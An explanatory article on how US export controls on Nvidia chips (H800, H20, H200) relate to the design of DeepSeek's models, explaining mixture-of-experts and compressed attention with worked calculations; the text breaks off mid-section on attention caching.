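# How US chip export controls affected the design of Chinese AI models

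## What did the controls restrict, and what does a language model need from a chip?

US export controls on AI chips forbid the sale of certain chips and chipmaking tools to China, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the controls in October 2022 and has revised them every year since. In response, Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, made weaker chips for Chinese buyers, the H800 after the 2022 rule and the H20 after the 2023 rule. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s.

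The usual claim about the controls is that Chinese developers could not buy the best chips, so they had to find model designs that use less computation and memory. They then published those designs, and developers elsewhere adopted them. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) reported that the H800 has slower links between chips "for regulatory compliance" and that they designed DeepSeek-V3 around this and other limits of the hardware. Their account supports part of the claim, but only for one model on one chip. The usual claim covers Chinese AI in general, and it includes the idea that the designs would have appeared later or not at all if the chips had been freely on sale.

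Whether a chip restriction can influence how models are designed depends on which chip capabilities it limits and how much models need them.

### How a language model uses a chip

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token based on the ones before it. Nearly all of this computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers. Training sets the numbers in those tables, which are called the model's parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, has 405 billion parameters.

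The tables are arranged in layers, and every token passes through all of them. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part computes three short lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then mixes those tokens' values, giving more weight to the ones whose keys match well. This lets the model use a name at the beginning of a sentence when it processes a pronoun near the end. The feed-forward part works on each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters. The designs at issue change one of these parts. Mixture-of-experts uses only a fraction of the feed-forward parameters for each token, and multi-head latent attention stores a compressed record of earlier tokens for the attention part.

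Training a model and using it, which engineers call inference, make different demands on a chip. During training, the text is known in advance, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together, compare the model's predictions with the actual text and adjust the parameters. During inference, the chip can also process the tokens in a user's prompt together, because they are all available at the start. But the model has to write its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

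The model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value is 128 numbers long, at two bytes a number. The cache therefore takes 126 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token, which agrees with the 516 kilobytes that Zhao and colleagues list for the model. A conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 52 gigabytes (GB). The H100, the unrestricted Nvidia chip from which the H800 derives, has 80 GB of memory in total.

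Three properties of the hardware limit all this work: how fast a chip calculates, how much memory it has and how fast it can read it, and how quickly chips can exchange data.

Arithmetic speed matters most in training. The arithmetic is counted in FLOP, each of which is one operation on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 405 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues calculate 2,448 billion FLOP per token, very close to the rule of thumb. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes a shortcut for tables in which half of the entries are zero, so the speed for ordinary tables is half as high, about 990 trillion. Even if it always ran at this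 theoretical maximum, a single H100 would need 78 years to train the model on a trillion tokens, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips.

A language model needs memory that is both large and fast. At two bytes each, the parameters of the 405-billion-parameter model alone take up 810 GB, more than ten H100s can hold. Speed matters because a chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before it can calculate with it. For this reason, AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second from its memory.

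Memory speed can limit how fast a chip writes an answer. A dense model of 30 billion parameters, for example, takes up 60 GB and fits on one H100. To write one token, the chip must read all 60 GB, which takes about 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at two FLOP per parameter, takes 0.06 milliseconds. The processor therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data, and a chip with twice the arithmetic speed would write no faster. Zhao and colleagues describe the same bottleneck in their own system, where memory access becomes the main limit on writing speed once the model works from a KV cache.

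Operators narrow this gap by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's next token. In the example, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading at about 295 users. This doesn't help with the KV cache, because each conversation has its own and the chip must read them all. Long conversations with many users therefore need a lot of memory capacity and bandwidth, even on a chip with arithmetic to spare.

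The third limit is interconnect bandwidth, the amount of data that chips can send one another per second. When a model is spread over several chips, each must wait for results from the others. Inside a server, Nvidia's chips communicate over a connection called NVLink. Between servers, the traffic usually runs over a much slower network such as InfiniBand. Bandwidth matters more when a model's parts have to exchange data often. Zhao and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek-V3, with its experts spread over many chips, could generate at most 67 tokens a second for one user if each chip sent data at 50 GB per second. At 900 GB per second, the maximum is about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical and could be reached only if nothing else slowed the system down.

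### October 2022: a limit on links

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), controlled a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. The first applied to the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. This threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches if it performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The second was a total data transfer rate of 600 GB per second to and from other chips, excluding connections to memory. The Bureau reviewed most applications to sell controlled chips to China under a presumption of denial.

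The H100 far exceeded both limits, with a score of about 15,800 on the arithmetic test and 900 GB per second from NVLink alone. But a chip was exempt if it stayed under either limit, and Nvidia chose to slow the links, cutting NVLink to 400 GB per second in the H800. Zhao and colleagues mention one other reduction, in arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need and language models hardly use. The A800, a corresponding version of the older A100, also had NVLink at 400 GB per second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. The cut probably had to leave some room below the limit for the H100's other external connection, which adds 128 GB per second. If the H800 kept that connection, its total was 528 GB per second.

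An H800 calculated as fast as an H100 at the precisions that matter for AI, but had less than half the bandwidth to other chips in the same server. The headline bandwidth figure adds both directions together. An H800 could send 200 GB per second in one direction over NVLink, and DeepSeek's engineers achieved about 160. Each chip's InfiniBand connection to other servers carried 50 GB per second in theory and about 40 in practice. The restriction made communication slower relative to calculation, so if this chip directly affected model design, the effect should appear as efforts to send less data between chips or to hide the time spent sending it.

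The controls could also limit how many chips a developer was able to get. DeepSeek had planned a network that could connect up to 16,384 chips. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the company deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints." A shortage of chips has a less specific effect than a slow link, because a developer with an eighth of the chips has an eighth of everything, including memory and arithmetic capacity. It gives the developer a reason to economise without favouring any particular design, much as a tight budget does for a small company anywhere.

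### October 2023: a limit on arithmetic

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security closed the loophole that had allowed H800 exports. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips below the old limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule, in force from 17 November 2023, dropped the test for links between chips. It kept the arithmetic score under a new name, total processing performance, and added performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density measure was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large forbidden chip with several small permitted ones.

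The thresholds for chips meant for data centres had two tiers. Sales to China again faced a presumption of denial if a chip had a total of at least 4,800, or a total of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A company could export some weaker chips below those limits after notifying the Bureau and waiting 25 days for a possible objection. This second tier covered chips with either a total of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a total of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H800, whose arithmetic performance Nvidia had barely changed, was now well over the 4,800 limit.

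Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just under the 2,400 threshold. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* gives its speed as 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 148 by 16 gives a total of 2,368. A chip with that total must also be larger than 740 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2, so the rule favoured a large, slow chip over a small one of the same speed. These figures come from press reports. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, a would-be buyer asked for official documentation and was told to contact the sales team.

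The H20 is a very different chip from the H800. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, so a training run that would take one H100 78 years would take one H20 more than 520. But it has more memory than the H100 (96 GB against 80), reads that memory faster (4.0 TB per second against 3.35), and connects to other chips at the full NVLink speed of 900 GB per second. The 2023 rule did not limit memory or links, so Nvidia had no reason to cut them.

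This combination works well for inference. With the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, an H20 needs 15 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.4 milliseconds for the arithmetic, so it writes for a single user slightly faster than an H100 does. The H20 is weaker when serving many users, because its arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters at about 37 simultaneous users, compared with about 295 on an H100. It is also weaker on long prompts, because processing a prompt is mostly arithmetic.

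The H20 had more and faster memory than the chip it replaced on the Chinese market, and DeepSeek's engineers report no cut to the H800's memory. These specifications complicate the usual claim that the controls led to designs that save memory. Developers using either chip had good reasons to save memory, but they were the same reasons that anyone serving long conversations to many users had, plus the general shortage of chips.

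### From December 2024 to January 2026: memory enters the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) brought high-bandwidth memory under control as a separate component, using a measure based on speed per unit of area. This affected Chinese chipmakers most, especially Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's and need such memory beside their processors. The H20, which came with its memory built in, remained on sale for the time being.

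In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued what became known as the diffusion rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to most of the world and offered easier access to countries and companies that accepted certain security conditions, according to the trade-law summary *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The Trump administration announced just before that deadline that it was withdrawing the rule, so it never had time to affect the design of chips or models.

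In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, the two properties that the 2023 rule had not restricted. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In July the administration changed course and said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

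The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, if a chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 meets both conditions. Nvidia lists the same arithmetic speed for it as for the H100, so its total processing performance is also about 15,800, and its 141 GB of memory has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. Sellers must declare the chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the rule does not limit it.

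A chip can be approved for export only if it is already on sale in the United States, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must check the chip's specifications before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. The presumption of denial remains for more powerful chips and for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

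The table compares the export rules with the chips' specifications. The H100 and H200 specifications come from Nvidia, and the H20's come from TweakTown. The H800's come from Zhao and colleagues, and the table uses the H100's values where they report no change. Arithmetic speeds are for 16-bit numbers and exclude the speedup from skipping zeros.

| Date | What the rule measured | Chip for China | Arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory speed | NVLink |
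|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | Nothing comparable | H100 (unrestricted, for comparison) | 990 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| October 2022 | Arithmetic score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s, both together | H800 | 990 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Total processing performance and performance density | H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| December 2024 | Speed of separate high-bandwidth memory per unit of area | None | | | | |
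| January 2025 (withdrawn in May) | Advanced chips sold almost anywhere in the world | None | | | | |
| April 2025 (reversed in July) | Memory and interconnect bandwidth at the level of the H20 | H20 halted, then licensed | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| January 2026 | Total processing performance below 21,000 and memory speed below 6.5 TB/s | H200, case by case | 990 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
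| November 2026 | Who uses chips in foreign data centres | None | | | | |

### 2026: chips outside China

The later changes of 2026 concern where a chip is located and who uses it. The withdrawal of the diffusion rule had left some doubt about whether the licence requirement of November 2023 still applied to Chinese-owned companies abroad. According to the legal commentary *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), guidance that the Bureau issued on 31 May confirmed that the requirement still applies to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

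Chinese developers' remaining option was to rent chips by paying a foreign company for time on a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, so that no chip had to enter China. The practice became a scandal in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former leader of Megaspeed International. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that this Singapore company provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The affair also revived a wider argument, covered in the Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), over whether Washington does enough to keep such chips from China.

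Days after the resignation, the government issued a new rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents it as a way to stop customers from using remote access to get around the existing limits. Foreign data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licence requirements, because the government sees a higher risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) emphasises third-party data centres, which will face much closer scrutiny. Reports differ on the starting date. ABC News wrote that the rule took effect at once, while *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe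 Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 19 November.

Rented chips complicate any attempt to explain a model's design by the export limits. A developer that trains on unrestricted chips in Malaysia does not have to work around slow NVLink or limited computing power per chip, whatever Nvidia may legally ship to China. The table therefore shows what the rules allowed, but only a developer's own account of its hardware can show which limits its engineers faced. DeepSeek has given such an account for V3.

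The new rule may narrow the gap between the restrictions on paper and in practice. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reported on 27 November that the fallout from the scandal could slow Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, three Chinese developers that had been closing in on their American rivals. Experts told the agency that the tighter curbs were already reducing access to chips in the short term and gave Beijing another reason to speed up the development of its own.

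## How does fine-grained mixture-of-experts save computation, and where did it come from?

DeepSeek-V3 uses a design called mixture-of-experts (MoE). It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, its active parameters, for any one token. The number of active parameters determines most of the arithmetic in training and inference. The remaining parameters still add to what the model can learn, because other tokens use them.

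### How an MoE layer works

A dense model has one feed-forward network per layer, while an MoE layer has several side by side, called experts, and a small component called the router.

The router gives every expert a score. It stores one list of numbers per expert, multiplies each list entry by entry with the numbers that represent the token, and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns these sums into positive scores that add up to 1. The layer then picks the experts with the highest scores, often two, and skips the others. It runs the token through the chosen experts, multiplies each expert's output by its score, and adds the results to the token's original numbers.

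As a formula, with u for the token's numbers on entering the layer and h for the numbers that leave it:

h = u + Σᵢ gᵢ · FFNᵢ(u)

FFNᵢ is the i-th expert. Its weight gᵢ equals its score sᵢ if that score is among the K highest, and zero otherwise. The score is sᵢ = exp(u · eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · eⱼ), where eᵢ is the router's list for expert i. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and K is 2. The layer computes 0.5 · FFN₁(u) + 0.3 · FFN₂(u) and never runs the other two experts, which halves the arithmetic. A developer can add experts, and so parameters, with almost no extra arithmetic as long as K stays the same.

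The router learns during training which experts to use, without anyone assigning them subjects, and the resulting division rarely follows human categories. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for subject specialists in Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral with eight experts per layer. They found that the router sent text from biology and philosophy papers to the experts in nearly the same proportions. The clearest patterns concerned the form of the text. For example, the router always sent the spaces that indent computer code to the same experts.

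### Many small experts and a few shared ones

Each of Mixtral's experts is as large as an ordinary feed-forward network, which was the usual choice at the time. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that this wastes parameters in two ways. With only 8 or 16 experts, each one receives many unrelated kinds of token and has to store knowledge about all of them. Several experts also learn the same things separately, because nearly every token requires some common knowledge.

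Their first change was to split each expert into several smaller ones and use proportionally more of them per token, a design known as fine-grained MoE. The total number of parameters and the amount of computation in the experts stay the same. If a layer has 16 experts and each token uses 2, the router can form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 different pairs. If the developer splits every expert into quarters, the layer has 64 experts, each token uses 8, and the router can form 4,426,165,368 combinations. The router can therefore match experts to tokens more finely, but finding out how much this improves the model takes experiments.

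The second change was to have a few shared experts process every token. The router chooses fewer of the other experts, so the amount of computation again stays the same. The shared experts can hold common knowledge, so the others no longer need their own copies of it. Dai and colleagues credit the prototype of this idea to Rajbhandari and colleagues, who used it in 2022 for engineering reasons.

### Keeping all the experts busy

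Unless training corrects for it, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) described how this imbalance reinforces itself, because the favoured experts get more training, become more useful, and so receive even higher scores. The neglected experts take up memory and contribute little. Imbalance also wastes time when the experts sit on different chips, because all the chips must wait for the busiest one.

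The traditional remedy for imbalance is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that developers add to the model's prediction error during training. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) used the form α · N · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ is its average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With 64 experts, the penalty is α if tokens and scores are spread equally and 64α if one expert takes everything. Training therefore lowers the scores of overloaded experts. Google's early designs, Switch and the older *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), also limited how many tokens an expert could accept per batch, and tokens that did not fit skipped the layer.

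The penalty pushes the parameters towards even use of the experts whether or not that improves predictions. If it is weak, the load stays uneven, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, avoids this trade-off by giving each expert a bias, an adjustable number that the layer adds to the expert's score when it picks the top K. After every batch of training text, the system lowers the bias of each expert that received more than its share and raises the bias of the others, by 0.001 each time. The bias affects only which experts the layer picks. The layer still weights their outputs by the original scores, so the correction never enters the prediction error.

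Wang and colleagues compared the auxiliary loss with the bias method on models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With the auxiliary loss, the busiest expert in the smaller model received on average 72 per cent more tokens than it would in an even split. The bias method reduced that excess to 4 per cent. In the larger model, it reduced the excess from 52 per cent to 4 per cent. Prediction improved only slightly, so most of the benefit was in the use of hardware. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, fell from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger.

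### What DeepSeek's experiments found

Dai and colleagues first tested their design on small models, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings. Each layer of their DeepSeekMoE model had 1 shared expert and 63 others, all a quarter of the usual size. Every token used the shared expert and 7 of the others. The baselines included Hash Layer, which assigns tokens to experts by a fixed rule instead of a learned router; Switch, which uses one full-size expert per token; and GShard, which uses two. The table shows each model's loss (lower is better) on the Pile, a large collection of test texts, and the percentage of TriviaQA trivia questions it answered correctly.

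| Model | Total parameters | Trillion FLOP per 2,000 tokens | Loss on the Pile | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.2 billion | 2.9 | 2.060 | 4.9 |
| Hash Layer | 2.0 billion | 2.9 | 1.932 | 6.5 |
| Switch | 2.0 billion | 2.9 | 1.881 | 8.9 |
| GShard | 2.0 billion | 4.3 | 1.867 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.0 billion | 4.3 | 1.808 | 16.6 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times as large | 2.9 billion | 5.8 | 1.808 | 15.7 |
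| Dense, with 16 times the feed-forward parameters | 2.0 billion | 24.6 | 1.806 | 16.5 |

GShard needed experts one and a half times as large to match DeepSeekMoE. The last row shows a dense model with roughly 2 billion parameters, whose performance Dai and colleagues treat as the upper limit for an MoE model of that size. DeepSeekMoE came very close to that limit with less than a fifth of the arithmetic.

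Further experiments tested the two changes separately. Splitting the experts into halves and then quarters improved overall performance each time. The evidence on shared experts is less clear. Switching off the shared expert in the finished model and using one more ordinary expert instead raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414. But this model had learned to rely on a shared expert, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done if trained without one. Adding a shared expert to GShard before training had a more modest effect, improving its results on most of the tests. Whether the model had one, two or four shared experts made almost no difference.

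The next model had 16.4 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek compared it with its own dense 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the same text. The MoE model needed 40 per cent of the arithmetic and did about as well overall. It answered 64.8 per cent of the TriviaQA questions correctly, against 59.7 for the dense model, but scored only 45.0 per cent against 48.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. It was also more than four points behind on two Chinese multiple-choice tests. Dai and colleagues attribute the lower multiple-choice scores to the attention part of the model, which had only 0.5 billion parameters against 2.5 billion in the dense model. If they are right, the weakness came from how they divided up the parameters and had little to do with the experts.

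In a preliminary run with 145 billion parameters, the design roughly matched a dense 67-billion-parameter model using 28.5 per cent of the arithmetic. A variant that used half as many experts per token needed only 18.2 per cent. The 145-billion-parameter model still trailed on multiple-choice questions, scoring 39.4 per cent on MMLU against the dense model's 45.1. Both models were trained on just 245 billion tokens, very few for their size, so the results are little guide to how fully trained models would compare.

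### The saving and its price

Zhao and colleagues put the compute needed to train the much larger DeepSeek-V3 at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. A single H100 that would need 78 years to train the Llama model on a trillion tokens would need about 8 for DeepSeek-V3 at the same speed. The saving is smaller compared with Qwen-72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen-72B takes 394 billion FLOP per token, so DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 per cent less.

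MoE doesn't save memory capacity. Any token may use any expert, so all of them have to be available. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes (GB), slightly more than a server with eight H800s can hold, while a dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on one chip. Jiang and colleagues note that Mixtral's memory needs also depend on its total of 47 billion parameters, even though it uses 13 billion per token.

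How much this design reduces the need for fast memory depends on the number of users. For a single user, the chip reads only the active parameters. Zhao and colleagues report that the full DeepSeek-V3 can generate nearly 20 tokens a second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has one consumer graphics chip. With many users, different tokens need different experts, so the system reads most of the experts at every step. Each expert processes only some of the tokens, on average about one in eleven in DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter model, where a token uses 6 of 64 ordinary experts. For an H100 to spend as much time calculating as reading, an operator would need roughly 3,100 simultaneous users, compared with 295 for a dense model.

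The other drawback is traffic between chips. When the experts are spread over many chips, each token's numbers have to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results have to travel back. In DeepSeek-V3, each token uses eight ordinary experts and one shared one. According to Zhao and colleagues, each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. For all nine experts, that comes to 189 kilobytes per token in each layer, or about 11.5 megabytes over 61 layers.

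Smaller experts make this worse because the amount of calculation per number sent is proportional to the expert's internal width, as Shazeer and colleagues worked out in 2017. They advised making experts larger on slow networks. Cutting an expert into quarters means the same calculation requires up to four times as much traffic. According to DeepSeek's report on its latest generation of models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each GB per second of bandwidth can support 6.1 trillion operations a second with the larger V4 model's experts. If all the traffic ran over an H800's InfiniBand connection, at 50 GB per second, that connection could support about 307 trillion operations a second, less than a third of what the chip can perform on 16-bit numbers.

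Fine-grained MoE is an odd match for the H800 because it saves arithmetic, which that chip could do at full speed, and uses more interconnect bandwidth, which was the chip's weak point. It fits a general shortage of chips much better. Dai and colleagues' early experiments, run on A100s and H800s, also mostly avoided the problem of slow links. Each of the small models fitted on one chip, and the 16-billion-parameter model kept all the experts of a layer on the same chip. The 145-billion-parameter run was the only one that split a layer's experts between chips, and it used four.

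### Where the design came from

The idea of combining several expert networks dates from 1991. Shazeer and colleagues at Google first applied it to very large language models in a 2017 paper. They added MoE layers to an older type of language model and built versions with up to 137 billion parameters. In one series of tests, they raised the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while keeping four active at a time and the arithmetic per word nearly constant. The largest model in this series had 24 per cent lower perplexity than a conventional model that used the same amount of computation. Its experts had only about a million parameters each, so using large numbers of small experts was not new in 2024.

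GShard brought the method to the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, in 2020. Lepikhin and colleagues replaced every second feed-forward network with an MoE layer and trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters in four days on 2,048 cores of Google's own AI chips. It translated better than their best dense model, which had 2.3 billion parameters and took more than ten times as much computing time to train. A year later, Fedus and colleagues simplified the router to send each token to one expert, partly to reduce communication, and scaled the model to a trillion parameters. Google wanted models that used fewer operations per token even though it had excellent access to chips.

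Mixtral then gave outside developers an open-weight MoE model to build on. It matched or beat Llama 2 70B, a dense model from Meta, on most tests with about a fifth of the active parameters. MoE's basic saving in computation was already well established when DeepSeek published its design in January 2024. DeepSeek's contribution was to deliberately use smaller experts, combine them with shared experts, and show that the combination worked better for the same amount of computation.

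Researchers in Poland were studying small experts at the same time. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, published in February and described DeepSeek's paper as concurrent work. They defined granularity, G, as the width of an ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert, so quarter-size experts have a G of 4. After more than 100 training runs with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters, they fitted this formula for the loss:

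loss = c + (g / G^γ + a) / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. With g = 2.1, γ = 0.58, a = 18.1 and α = 0.115, splitting each expert into four lowers the loss as much as increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 1.7. This is close to DeepSeek's result that GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to match its model, although the two groups used different data and DeepSeek's model also had a shared expert. According to the formula, even infinitely small experts would lower the loss no more than a 2.6-fold increase in parameters would.

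In practice the limit comes sooner because the router has to score every expert, so its work grows with their number. In one of the Warsaw group's small models, a granularity of 8 gave the best result for a given training time, and at 16 the extra computation for routing outweighed the gain. Larger models can use finer experts, and the predicted best granularity rises to 64 for the largest compute budgets. Krajewski and colleagues estimated that a well-designed MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and that this ratio exceeds 40 above 10²⁵ FLOP. The larger figure is an extrapolation far beyond their experiments. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares its scaling law with five earlier ones, of which only the one by Krajewski and colleagues accounts for granularity.

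The American company Databricks released a large fine-grained model, DBRX, soon afterwards. According to its *Introducing DBRX*, the model has 132 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active, and each token uses 4 of 16 experts. That allows 1,820 combinations of experts, 65 times as many as Mixtral's 28. Gilbane's *Databricks launches DBRX* (March 2024) reported that the company had trained it on Nvidia's cloud service. DBRX is weaker evidence of independent invention than the Polish work, because its developers could have read DeepSeek's paper, which appeared two months earlier. Its experts are also much less finely divided than DeepSeek's.

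DeepSeek-V3 as a whole also combines DeepSeek's own innovations with those of other developers. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 17 innovations behind the model's initial training and found that DeepSeek had developed 5 of them. He warns that companies tend to cite their own work, so even this share may be too high. Developers without a chip embargo were therefore already moving in this direction, though this doesn't establish whether DeepSeek would have made the same choices with unlimited chips.

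### What DeepSeek-V4 kept and changed

V4 keeps the small experts, the shared expert and the bias method of load balancing, along with a slight penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, or about 3 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent in V3. Each layer has one shared expert and 384 ordinary ones, and each token uses six of the ordinary ones. The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token and has 256 ordinary experts per layer.

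DeepSeek changed how it assigns tokens to experts by replacing the function that computes the scores and dropping V3's limit on how many servers a token's experts could occupy. In the first three layers, a fixed rule now assigns experts by the token's identity, so the same word piece always goes to the same experts. This is the Hash Layer method, which had performed worse than learned routers in the 2024 tests. Dai and colleagues had found that the load was especially slow to even out in the first layer, so they used an ordinary feed-forward network there. A fixed rule may allow experts in the early layers without that difficulty.

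V4 stores the parameters of its ordinary experts as 4-bit numbers to save memory. V4-Pro has about 1.55 trillion of these parameters, which take up roughly 770 GB at 4 bits and would take up twice that at 8 bits.

The enormous MoE layers also made training less stable. The loss sometimes spiked, which DeepSeek's engineers traced to extreme values in the MoE layers that the routing seemed to make worse. They capped the values inside the experts. When a spike occurred, they also rewound training a short way and had the router choose experts for a while using slightly older parameters than the rest of the model. Both measures worked, but the engineers write that they don't yet fully understand why.

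## How does compressed attention save memory, and where did it come from?

Mixture-of-experts changes only the feed-forward part of a model, so it does not shrink the KV cache. DeepSeek reduces the cache with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one short compressed vector (a list of numbers) per token instead of full keys and values. Among DeepSeek's later models, V3.2 reads only a selected part of the cache, and V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens.

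### Why the cache limits writing speed

Each attention layer runs many attention computations side by side, called heads. One head may link a pronoun to a name while another links a closing bracket to the opening one. In the original design, multi-head attention, every head has its own query, key and value for each token. The size of the cache is then:

cache in bytes = 2 × heads × numbers per head × layers × bytes per number × tokens

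DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, with 128 attention heads per layer and 128 numbers per head (DeepSeek, 2024, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*). With multi-head attention and two bytes per number, one token would take up 2 × 128 × 128 × 61 × 2 = 3,997,696 bytes, or about 4 megabytes, where the first 2 counts one key and one value. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would need about 400 GB, the entire memory of five H800s.

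The chip must also reread this whole cache for every token it generates. It performs one multiplication and one addition for each two-byte number it reads, or one operation per byte. An H100 can perform about 295 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte, so its processor would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time during this step.

The problem grows with the length of the text. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical estimates that attention causes 70 to 80 per cent of the total delay when a model writes with 64,000 tokens of earlier text. Training and prompt processing, which handle many tokens at once, largely avoid this bottleneck.

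### Sharing keys and values between heads

Researchers at Google began to shrink the cache years before the export controls. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, calculated how much memory a model has to access per arithmetic operation while it writes. Noam Shazeer, who had also led the 2017 work on mixture-of-experts, found that the amount is proportional to:

n/d + 1/b

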